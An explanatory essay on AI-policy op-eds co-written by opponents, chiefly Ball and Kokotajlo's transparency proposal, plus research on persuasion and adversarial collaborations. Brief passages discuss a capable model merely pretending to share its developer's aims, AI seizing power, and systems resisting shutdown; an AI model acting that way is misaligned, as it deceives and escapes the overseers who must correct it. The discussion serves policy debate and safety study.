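# Op-eds co-written by ideological opponents as an AI policy strategy

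## The 2024 TIME op-ed by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo

A joint op-ed is an opinion article in which authors who openly disagree argue for a proposal they share. It addresses decision-makers, such as legislators and their staff, governors, and executives at the companies a law would bind. On most questions about artificial intelligence, these readers can find a credible expert for either side. Two opponents who sign the same text try to show them something both sides would accept. The main example in AI policy is *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, which Dean W. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published in Time on 15 October 2024. Ball had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Kokotajlo had supported it. Together they proposed that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, tell the public far more about what they are building.

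### The fight over SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against intruders, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The bill would have forbidden releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model acting largely on its own, or similarly grave harm. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could also have sued them. If a violation caused harm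 or an imminent threat to the public, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. He objected that it looked only at the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. (A year later to the day, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records, the state enacted a different law on frontier developers, SB 53.)

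The dispute over the bill did not follow party lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the bill bipartisan. It passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who favoured it. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic came round to it after amendments. The senator who introduced the bill and the governor who vetoed it were both Democrats. Ball and Kokotajlo were opponents only in that they disagreed about how far government should regulate AI developers, and neither wrote on behalf of a party.

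Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. The day after Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball called the bill "sweeping" in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and mocked its supporters for describing it as light touch. He explained his objections in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a podcast with the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier. He said nobody knew what the bill's requirement of "reasonable care" meant for a technology changing so fast. He also could not see how future models could be both highly capable and open source, meaning free for anyone to download and modify, without exposing their makers to liability. But he thought one late amendment, which would have made companies publish their safety plans, was a good idea in its own right.

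Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and policy. He left in April 2024 because he no longer believed the company would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. By AGI he means AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He described his departure in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, podcaster Nathan Labenz's interview with him and Dean Ball, recorded soon after the op-ed appeared. OpenAI's exit papers barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Labenz understood that the equity was worth millions of dollars and made up most of Kokotajlo's wealth. After press coverage, OpenAI changed its policy and he kept the equity. By October he was running the AI Futures Project, a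 small forecasting group.

### From private conversation to a shared worry

After the veto, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces and working on audits, whistleblower protections or transparency separately. Scott Alexander quoted the offer at length on Astral Codex Ten but doubted it. He wrote that supporters had already watered the bill down and the big technology companies had fought it anyway, so it was up to Ball to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker one. He described the mood on his side with a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise." The op-ed showed that Ball himself would accept less, but it did not bring in a company or an investor.

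Ball was already working on the text by 4 October, when he told Rozenshtein and colleagues that he was writing a transparency proposal with a friend. In Time, the two men explain their collaboration only briefly. They disagreed about SB 1047 and "disagree still", but in private they had found "wide areas of agreement" about the state of AI. The interview gives more detail. Ball had read *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo published in 2021, and thought its picture of 2024 strikingly accurate. He said he could not easily discount the catastrophic scenarios of someone with that record. Since August he had also become confident enough that very capable AI was coming soon to want policy to take account of it. Kokotajlo had been firmly against open-source AGI but had recently warmed to it, because he had become more worried about secrecy and concentrated control.

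The leading companies do the most advanced research and seldom publish it. The op-ed's main worry is that a system that could change the world might therefore exist for some time with only its makers and a few senior officials aware of it, a situation it calls "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government." On The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo explained how this could concentrate power. A developer spends billions of dollars on one training run and can then copy the resulting mind cheaply, and whoever controls the data centre controls all the copies. If the copies obey perfectly, the people at the top have a more complete hold on their workforce or army than any dictator has had. Ball disputed some of the details but shared the fear, picturing an intelligence agency, a trading firm and a drug company with superintelligence while everyone else went without. Because the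 people holding this power would include both corporate executives and the executive branch, someone who distrusts government and someone who distrusts AI companies can both object to it.

Ball and Kokotajlo also argued that companies know much more than voters or legislators about where AI is heading, and that people who are guessing may pass a foolish law or fail to pass one they need.

### The four measures

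Under the first measure, a developer would tell the public when it first saw a model in development reach a major new capability. It could withhold how it achieved the result, and could even stay anonymous if the AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing and guidance, handled the announcement. What counts as major would depend on the company's own safety plan. In the interview, Ball gave the example of Anthropic's plan, which sorts models into numbered safety levels. The first model to move from level 2 to level 3 would trigger a notice. This asks little of companies, but a developer with a vague plan might never have anything to announce. Outsiders could at least see that the plan was vague, because Ball said the scheme would also require companies to publish their plans, which most had already done.

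Second, Ball and Kokotajlo propose a general expectation that frontier developers publish their model specs. A model spec is a document in which a developer states how it wants its model to behave and which principles take priority when they conflict. OpenAI had published one for ChatGPT, and Anthropic had published the "constitution" it uses in training. Ball and Kokotajlo don't name anything that developers may leave out. A public spec helps users tell a fault from a design choice and lets outside readers spot mistakes in the design. They give the most weight to a democratic reason, that people should know what goals a system is following once government and the economy run on it.

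Kokotajlo explained to Labenz why hidden instructions trouble him. OpenAI's spec describes a chain of command that ranks the company's instructions first, those of the business building an app on the model second, and the user's last. Neither law nor industry custom required anyone to reveal the upper levels. Google's Gemini had caused a scandal when its concealed instructions led it to put racially diverse people into pictures whether or not the user wanted them. Kokotajlo found that episode mostly silly, but he would find similar secrecy terrifying with AGI, when everyone might be taking advice from systems whose real agenda only a few people in one room had seen.

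The third measure would have companies publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a particular system will not cause serious harm. A safety case would explain why the model will follow its intended goals, or at least justify believing that it will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact the public version to protect intellectual property, and they would not need a regulator's approval. The safety cases are meant for scientists and the public, who could criticise the argument but not block the model.

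Other industries use the term for something stricter, sometimes with a numerical estimate of risk, and critics accused Kokotajlo of "safety washing" for weakening the standard. He replied on The Cognitive Revolution that the document should be longer for more dangerous models. For GPT-4, he said, a paragraph would be enough to explain that people fear AI will seize power but this model is too dumb to try. A far more capable system might only be pretending to share its developer's aims, so the developer should provide pages of experiments and explain why they count as evidence. Kokotajlo had heard colleagues at OpenAI argue about this problem over lunch. Some took it seriously, some had a solution in mind, and others dismissed it. He wanted academics to be able to join the discussion.

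The fourth measure, whistleblower protection, is a legal ban on punishing employees who report violations or serious risks. Ball and Kokotajlo offered the final SB 1047 version as a starting point instead of drafting a new one, judging it "reasonably close to the ideal." Under that version, an employee could go to California's attorney general or labor commissioner with reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the company had broken no law. Under the bill, contractors, some unpaid advisers and corporate officers counted as employees, and developers also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

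The section protected employees who reported to those two offices, but it did not allow them to publish company secrets. Ball and Kokotajlo both wanted this limit. Ball reasoned that employees often cannot substantiate a complaint without revealing intellectual property, so complaints have to go privately to the government. SB 1047 prohibited retaliation outright, but in conversation both sounded willing to accept less. Ball spoke of protection from lawsuits, and Kokotajlo said he cared more that reporting be legal than that the person keep the job. Ball still considered whistleblower protection the only indispensable measure of the four. The other three did not include government audits, so an insider's report would be the main way to learn that a company had ignored its own published plan.

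### What the two still disputed

Ball and Kokotajlo want transparency for different reasons. Ball told Labenz that the next couple of years should be mostly a period of self-governance, with informal rules in place of hard law. He expects rules that legislators write in advance to backfire. He thinks good information would sharpen the incentives of companies, employees and officials, and he hopes disclosure will make heavy regulation unnecessary for a while. Kokotajlo wants regulation that moves decisions about frontier AI from companies to government and the public. If only one measure could be mandated, he would choose transparency. He sees it as groundwork for heavier regulation later, and he hopes it will make that regulation competent.

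They also view OpenAI differently. Kokotajlo thinks a company racing its rivals will convince itself that what it needs to do is safe, and he thinks this applies to the whole industry. He said that, as far as he knew, the closest thing OpenAI had to a technical plan for controlling AGI was a two- or three-page appendix, and that most people he had asked expected the plan to fail. Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, saw OpenAI as a young company under extraordinary strain and called the leading developers "pretty responsible actors". But he added that his hunch about a company's culture should not determine policy.

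This rests on a technical question about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Ball's instinct is that engineers can muddle through by fixing faults as they appear. Kokotajlo accepts that method for today's models and compares it to test flights of an empty rocket. Once a company is about to put a system in charge of its own research, he thinks the right comparison is a launch with a crew. Ball conceded that he did not know who was right and that companies have an incentive to assume the easier answer. This is perhaps their strongest point of agreement, because most of the evidence that could settle the question is inside the companies.

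The op-ed's wording avoids each of these disputes. Every measure can be adopted as "public policy or as a voluntary commitment", so Ball does not have to endorse a mandate and Kokotajlo does not have to give one up. For model specs, the op-ed also allows industry standards. Companies would measure new capabilities against their own plans, so the two men do not have to agree on a legal threshold. Safety cases would go to readers with no approval power. On whistleblowers, the phrase "starting point" leaves both men room to bargain later.

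This flexibility means a company could simply promise not to punish whistleblowers and then decide for itself whether to keep the promise, which would do little for an employee who needs legal protection. The op-ed also sets no penalties and doesn't specify who could intervene if a published safety case were alarming. A legislator who wanted a bill would still have had to settle most of the issues disputed in the fight over SB 1047.

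### Would companies comply in good faith?

Labenz supported the proposal but also criticised it, describing how a company could get around it. He had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and he remembered the appeal of early access and the lack of guidance on what to do with his concerns. If a company's leaders were determined to reach AGI first and willing to take more risk than the public would accept, he said, they could push out the employees most likely to report them and tell fewer people what was going on. They could also abandon the written spec, train the model to maximise users' ratings, and present this as letting the people decide.

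Ball answered the first point by guessing that about 250 people really matter at these companies, that many of them have integrity, and that their employers cannot do without them. Kokotajlo conceded that every potential whistleblower might be fired or shut out of the important decisions, but still thought the protections worth having. Ball replied that internal secrecy was growing anyway for security reasons, and that public documents would at least let outside criticism reach researchers who read the same social media as everyone else. He did not expect companies to drop their specs to escape scrutiny, because making a model behave as intended is part of making a product that works.

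Kokotajlo mostly agreed with that last point for the present but expected it to stop being true. He imagined a technique that lets researchers read a model's actual reasoning but triples the computing power needed for the same performance. A company would then have to choose between the safer system and the cheaper one. His example strengthens Labenz's objection, since the company would be most tempted to cheat when disclosure mattered most. Neither Kokotajlo nor Ball claimed to know how to handle a company that acts in bad faith.

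Labenz asked why they would not go one step further and have a government agency or an accredited third party inspect the training process. Kokotajlo said yes at once and predicted that Ball would refuse, but Ball did not. He explained that by self-governance he meant more than companies supervising themselves. He hoped for a network of independent evaluators like METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and compared the task to the rise of marine insurance, a private institution that developed over centuries to manage the risks of trade. He objected to having government do the job because he thought it would produce an AI that never says anything offensive and would neglect the serious dangers. Kokotajlo granted that governments had botched many things and said he favoured them only for "lack of better options".

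The gap was therefore narrower than the op-ed suggests. Eleven days before it appeared, Ball had told Rozenshtein and colleagues that audits, at least of companies' safety plans, might be among the parts of SB 1047 worth saving. Yet the op-ed's four measures don't include third-party audits, and the two men never said why. Judging from their exchange, the likely obstacle was who would employ the auditors.

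Labenz remained unconvinced on compliance. In his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution episode, released after the November 2024 election, he said he hoped to see all four measures enacted but still wanted mandatory outside testing. He also praised the collaboration and said more people in the debate should copy it. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* later quoted the op-ed, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, as part of a growing call for transparency. It introduced Ball and Kokotajlo as AI governance researchers and noted that Ball was by then a White House adviser, but did not mention that they had been on opposite sides of SB 1047.

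## Why an opponent's signature can persuade a policymaker

A legislator who knows that the op-ed's authors had quarrelled over SB 1047 can draw two conclusions beyond what she learns from its four measures. She may decide that the proposal is sound, because two informed people who worry about different dangers both examined it and neither found a reason to refuse. Or she may decide that it is politically safe to back, because some of the people who would normally attack it have already accepted it.

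Whether a measure is sound and whether it is politically safe are separate questions. Opponents may agree on a text because it is too vague to bother anyone, which makes it safe but not very useful. A measure can also be sound even though both camps would punish anyone who voted for it. Economists who study advice have mostly asked when a listener can trust what an expert says, while political scientists who study lobbying have asked which alliances get the policies they want.

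### Advice that goes against the adviser's leaning

The economic theory starts from an adviser who knows more than the person he advises and wants something slightly different. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such an adviser will not report exactly what he knows. In equilibrium, where neither person can gain by changing behaviour alone, he divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which one contains the truth.

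Suppose a legislator has to set the strictness of a safety rule on a scale from 0 to 1. The right setting depends on how dangerous the technology is, which only her adviser knows, and she starts out considering every value equally likely. The adviser is a safety advocate who always wants the rule 0.1 stricter than she would. If she took his word for the exact figure, he would add 0.1 every time. But she can believe him if he says only whether the right setting is below 0.3 ("low") or above it ("high"). She then sets the rule at the middle of that range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right setting is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the right setting is on.

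A policymaker learns more from a safety advocate who reports "low" than from one who reports "high". She expected "high" from him, and it leaves a range 0.7 wide. "Low" goes against his leaning and narrows the range to 0.3.

Calvert (1985) concluded that a rational decision-maker using imperfect political advice should, in some reasonable circumstances, seek out advisers who share her leaning, even if their advice is no easier to get. Only a strong surprise could change her mind, and an ally's objection is one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. On this reasoning, which signature matters more depends on the reader. A legislator who disliked SB 1047 learns more from Ball's name, and one who liked it learns from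 Kokotajlo's that a much weaker measure may still be worth having.

A joint op-ed gives a policymaker two advisers at once. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. She never gains by consulting both if they lean the same way, but always does if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, one round of advice won't bring out everything the experts know, though an extended debate with a chance for rebuttal can.

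Krishna and Morgan's model supports hearing both sides separately more than it supports a joint text. Their decision-maker hears from each expert and can use one to check the other. Co-authors settle their differences before she reads the text, and they may have traded concessions to do so. Ball and Kokotajlo's long interview with Labenz is closer to the model than their op-ed is. A second adviser also doesn't always help. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader with one loyal adviser and one who is better informed but more biased. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to stop consulting the loyal one, because that keeps the informed one truthful.

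### How much one signature is worth

The numbers in this example are also invented. A legislator gives a proposal a 30 per cent chance of being acceptable to both camps. She thinks a given opponent would sign it with probability 0.4 if it is acceptable and 0.05 if it is not, since he might sign an unacceptable proposal out of carelessness or fondness for his co-author. Then she sees his signature. The signature is 8 times as probable if the proposal is acceptable as it is if the proposal is not (0.4 divided by 0.05), and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her original odds of 3 to 7 by 8 gives 24 to 7, a chance of about 77 per cent.

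A refusal would have changed her estimate much less, because opponents usually refuse. The ratio for a refusal is 0.6 divided by 0.95, about 0.63, so her estimate would have fallen only to 21 per cent. A supporter's signature would also have made little difference. If a supporter would sign with probability 0.95 when both camps can accept the proposal and 0.8 when they can't, his signature would have raised her estimate only to 34 per cent.

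The 77 per cent figure is only about whether the proposal is acceptable, so it doesn't show whether the proposal is any good. To judge that, a policymaker would have to ask how readily this opponent would sign something harmless but useless, and the opponent might do so quite readily.

### Hand-picked partners

The calculation also assumes that the organisers asked one opponent and he said yes. The published article would look the same if they could approach 20 such people and needed only one to sign. If the proposal is acceptable to both camps, at least one signature is then practically certain. If it is not, and the 20 decide independently, the chance that they all refuse is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the organisers still get a signature about 64 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and the legislator's estimate rises only from 30 to about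 40 per cent.

It would help a policymaker to know how many people refused to sign. If the organisers ask one person at a time and stop at the first yes, each refusal multiplies the signature's likelihood ratio by 0.63. The ratio is 8 if the first person signs, about 5 if the second does and about 2 if the fourth does. If the sixth person is the first to agree, it is 0.8, which makes the signature slight evidence against the proposal. Organisers have little reason to say how many people refused, but a legislator's staff can ask.

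The signature of an untypical opponent is also weaker evidence, even if he is the only person they ask. Someone who fought a bill but already liked the idea in the new text might sign with probability 0.9 if both camps would accept the text and 0.6 if they would not. That gives a ratio of 1.5 and an estimate of 39 per cent. Ball partly fits this description because he had praised the publication of safety plans before the op-ed appeared. Anyone who followed him closely therefore had less to learn from his signature than someone who knew him only as a critic of SB 1047.

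The best protection is a partner with a public record of opposition, because the legislator can check what he usually rejects. It also helps if the op-ed lists what the two authors still disagree about, which Ball and Kokotajlo's did not. Without that list, she may suspect that he has changed sides, in which case she can learn little from his views about the camp he left. It also helps if the partner has his own following, because he then has something to lose by signing a text his readers would hate. If they stay with him, that is some evidence that a politician could survive backing it too. Even with these safeguards, she can't tell how many other people refused to sign.

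### Whether op-eds change professionals' minds

A second signature is of little use if op-eds don't persuade anyone. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested whether they do, using five real op-eds that all argued for libertarian positions. They recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each to read one of the op-eds or none. Everyone then answered the same policy questions. The researchers repeated the experiment with four of the op-eds on 2,181 professionals, including journalists, think-tank scholars, congressional staff, and state legislative policymakers and their staff.

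Members of the public who read an op-ed moved towards its author's view by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the topic. Among the professionals, three of the four op-eds shifted opinion by 0.41 to 0.79 points, while the one on veterans' health care made almost no difference on the main question. *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives corrected average effects on broader scales built from several questions: 0.52 standard deviations for the public and 0.28 for the professionals. Reading an op-ed also raised the share of people who agreed with its author by 20 percentage points among the public and 12 among the professionals. About half the effect remained after ten days, and among the public it had declined little further after a month.

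These effects were measured in people who were shown the article. Many would otherwise have skipped it, and Coppock and colleagues say their estimates may be an upper bound. They also estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches only about 0.2 per cent of American adults. This small reach matters less for a joint op-ed on AI, which is aimed at a small number of particular readers. Op-eds may also reach those readers second-hand, since Coppock and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that lawmakers routinely circulate them to colleagues during debates.

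Only around 7 per cent of the about 32,500 professionals emailed for the experiment took part, and the article gives one result for all of them, so the effect on legislative staff is unknown. More importantly, none of the op-eds had authors who disagreed with each other. The only one with two authors was by colleagues at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that employed two of the researchers and paid the survey respondents. One-sided op-eds still moved people who might have resisted them, and an opponent's signature would have to improve on that effect. Democrats on Mechanical Turk shifted by 0.58 points on average, compared with 0.88 for Republicans.

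### Endorsements from both sides

The closest experiment to a joint op-ed is Pereira's field study of local officials, *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* (2021). In February 2018 he worked with Welcoming America, a nonprofit that encourages local governments to include immigrants, on an email to 18,741 US city and county officials. The email advertised a certification programme that Salt Lake County had joined, and it quoted praise of immigrants from an op-ed that a Republican and a Democrat had both signed. Pereira could therefore truthfully attribute the quotation to the Republican, to the Democrat or to both, and he assigned the three versions at random.

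Of the officials who opened the email, 38.3 per cent clicked on at least one link. Those who saw only the other party's name were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click than those who saw only their own party's. Officials who saw both names were no more likely to click than those who saw only the other party's (the difference was 0.6 points, well within chance), and they clicked on fewer links than those who saw only their own party's. Even in competitive districts, where voters tend to reward moderate policies, the joint endorsement did no better.

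This result is awkward for anyone planning a joint op-ed. If officials were using the endorsement to judge the policy's content, agreement between the parties should have reassured them more than the other party's word alone. Pereira thinks the results fit better with people favouring their own group. He suggests, though he did not test it, that people also distrust members of their own side who work with the other. Democrats account for most of the effect, which is even stranger under the theory that officials learn from endorsements, because a Republican's support for an immigrant inclusion programme is surprising and should therefore be informative.

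Voters can react the same way. In January 2021, Loepp and Kelly asked a national sample of Republicans whether pandemic relief cheques should rise from $600 to $2,000 (*Experiment shows Republicans' fealty to Trump overrides their desire for stimulus money*, 2021). Some read that Donald Trump supported the increase, some that Nancy Pelosi and congressional Democrats did, and some that all of them did. Among strong Republicans, support after the joint endorsement was much closer to support after the Democrats' endorsement alone than after Trump's alone.

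An unexpected endorsement from the reader's own side seems to help. For *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2015), Butler, Volden and colleagues described left-leaning zoning and home foreclosure policies to local officials across the United States. Conservatives were normally less interested in learning about them than liberals were. When told that Republicans had tried the policy elsewhere, conservatives became as interested as liberals who had not been told this, and about two-thirds wanted to know more. Telling conservatives that the policy had worked had the same effect. Butler and Pereira ran two more experiments on local officials for *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?*, and Pereira reports that officials were 11.5 per cent less willing to adopt a conservative policy when the other party endorsed it.

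So a joint op-ed gives each reader an ally to trust, but the opponent's name beside the ally's may undo much of the benefit. It is hard to say whether this happens in AI policy, because all of these experiments used party labels. Ball and Kokotajlo signed as people who disagreed about regulation, and the fight over SB 1047 cut across party lines. A reader with no party loyalty at stake might judge the second name on its merits. Pereira also measured clicks on an email, and a click commits an official to nothing, whereas a legislator who backs a bill has to defend it.

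### What coalition research adds

Studies of lobbying are more encouraging, though they deal with organisations rather than individual authors. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, the political scientist Geoff Lorenz described his study of which interest groups publicly took positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die in committee, but the ones that committees took up tended to have supporters from many different industries and causes. Having many supporters was no advantage in itself, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

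Lorenz explains this by the shortage of committee time. Chairs want to spend it on bills that can survive later votes, and a varied set of backers suggests that a bill can. The link was stronger when control of the government was split between parties, which is when chairs have most reason to worry about a bill's survival. Varied backing is therefore evidence that a bill might pass, but the bill could still be bad policy.

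In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions got their way more often on issues that drew many lobbyists, but less often on issues that drew few. Junk argues that when many groups lobby on an issue, policymakers fear a backlash more and the members of a mixed coalition have a stronger reason to overcome their differences. By that reasoning, frontier AI regulation in California in 2024 was a promising subject for a joint op-ed, while an obscure technical standard would not be.

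American agencies seem to behave differently. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined joint comments by interest groups on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that mixed different kinds of organisation, but did not favour those from bipartisan coalitions. Coalitions also had more influence when a rule attracted little attention. This last finding concerns coalitions in general, so it does not directly contradict Junk's, but it is a reason not to assume her result holds for every kind of policymaker.

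These studies compare coalitions that people chose to form. Groups may be more willing to ally with rivals when a proposal already looks likely to succeed, and the alliance would then get credit for a success that would have happened anyway. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see its bipartisanship as a sign of likely success. A joint op-ed might work indirectly in this way, by attracting organisations that then do the lobbying.

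LaPira's experiment in *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2011) did use congressional staff, who took part in simulated lobbying on health policy. He varied whether the coalition lobbying them was credible and whether it argued from values or from evidence. The staffers gave priority to issues that credible coalitions backed, which supports the idea that busy readers look at who is asking. But LaPira tested credibility, and a coalition can be credible without including ideological opponents.

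Two people who co-write an op-ed can offer a legislator much less than a coalition can, because they have no members to mobilise and often no staff to follow up with the legislator's office. No published experiment appears to have measured what the second signature adds by having legislators or their staff read the same article under either one name or the names of two known opponents.

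## Other joint texts by people who disagree about AI

Opponents can also write together in an adversarial collaboration, where they agree on a method or a text that will show where and why they differ. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, proposed this as a replacement for the usual academic exchange of critique and rejoinder. They believed the idea was new, but four months later the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) conceding that Edwin Locke had already run a similar project with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

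### A method for locating a disagreement

Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about why most people get a well-known puzzle wrong. Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fits a stereotype. Hertwig suspected that some of them misread "and", taking "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean the two groups added together. He proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that it would eliminate the error, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

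Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. She asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. In the first experiment, the students also estimated an unrelated category, high school teachers. The average estimate was 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's phrase, a gap Kahneman had predicted. Each man could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig dropped the extra category, and the gap disappeared (21.4 against 21.8). Kahneman added five extra categories and had students rank everything before estimating, and the gap returned (14.3 against 22.8).

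None of the three had expected the extra categories to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the stereotype. They still disagreed about why, so each wrote his own discussion section.

Mellers and colleagues made eight suggestions for adversarial collaborations. Before collecting data, each side should name results that would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter should write these down. The arbiter should control the data and be free to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. The collaboration should be judged by whether it produces surprising results and new hypotheses to test, even if the two sides still disagree at the end. Psychologists still use the method. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two American studies with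 6,181 participants on whether political ideology affects how readily people update their beliefs.

Opponents who write an op-ed together want the reader to support something, and explaining their disagreement in detail would take space and might weaken their case. They have no arbiter and don't have to say what would change their minds. A legislator who reads the Time op-ed learns what Ball and Kokotajlo both want, but she would have to listen to their interview to learn why their reasons differ.

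### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, tried adversarial collaboration on AI in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. Rosenberg (2025) later presented the project in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, as a test of the method's limits. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in the field, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and the other two were specialists.

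Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Even this small convergence was partly a response to the news, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

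Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. Their differing expectations for the next few years explained little of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change each side's views the most. One of the best was whether METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points.

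Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the medians were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group.

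The study had 22 participants, many of them recruited through the funder's own network, so it can't show how AI experts in general would behave. But it suggests that someone organising a joint op-ed should not wait for the writers to agree about the danger. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. People who think that way can support the same proposal even though their estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

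### Common ground between two rival forecasts

Two texts published in April 2025 came to represent opposite views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will change the economy gradually.

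The two teams debated in public several times that year. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It mainly argued that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would overcome any obstacle the other side could name. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this "mostly talks past us". They think the main obstacles to AI's influence lie outside the technology, in institutions and people's habits, so an AI that redesigned itself would still face them.

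They also said a middle ground is hard to find because each view is a connected set of assumptions about how technology changes society, and someone who takes half from each may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". If they are wrong, they said, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They thought it more useful to find policies that both sides could support despite their beliefs. They recommended moderated private conversations, edited before publication, because people can ask stupid questions in them. They had already taken part in eight to ten such conversations.

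*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. It drew partly on a two-day workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looked there for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with both teams at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. His co-authors, including Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Eli Lifland, revised it a few times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

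The first five of the essay's eleven points are predictions about AI. AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology. Most current benchmarks will soon be too easy, yet AI may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

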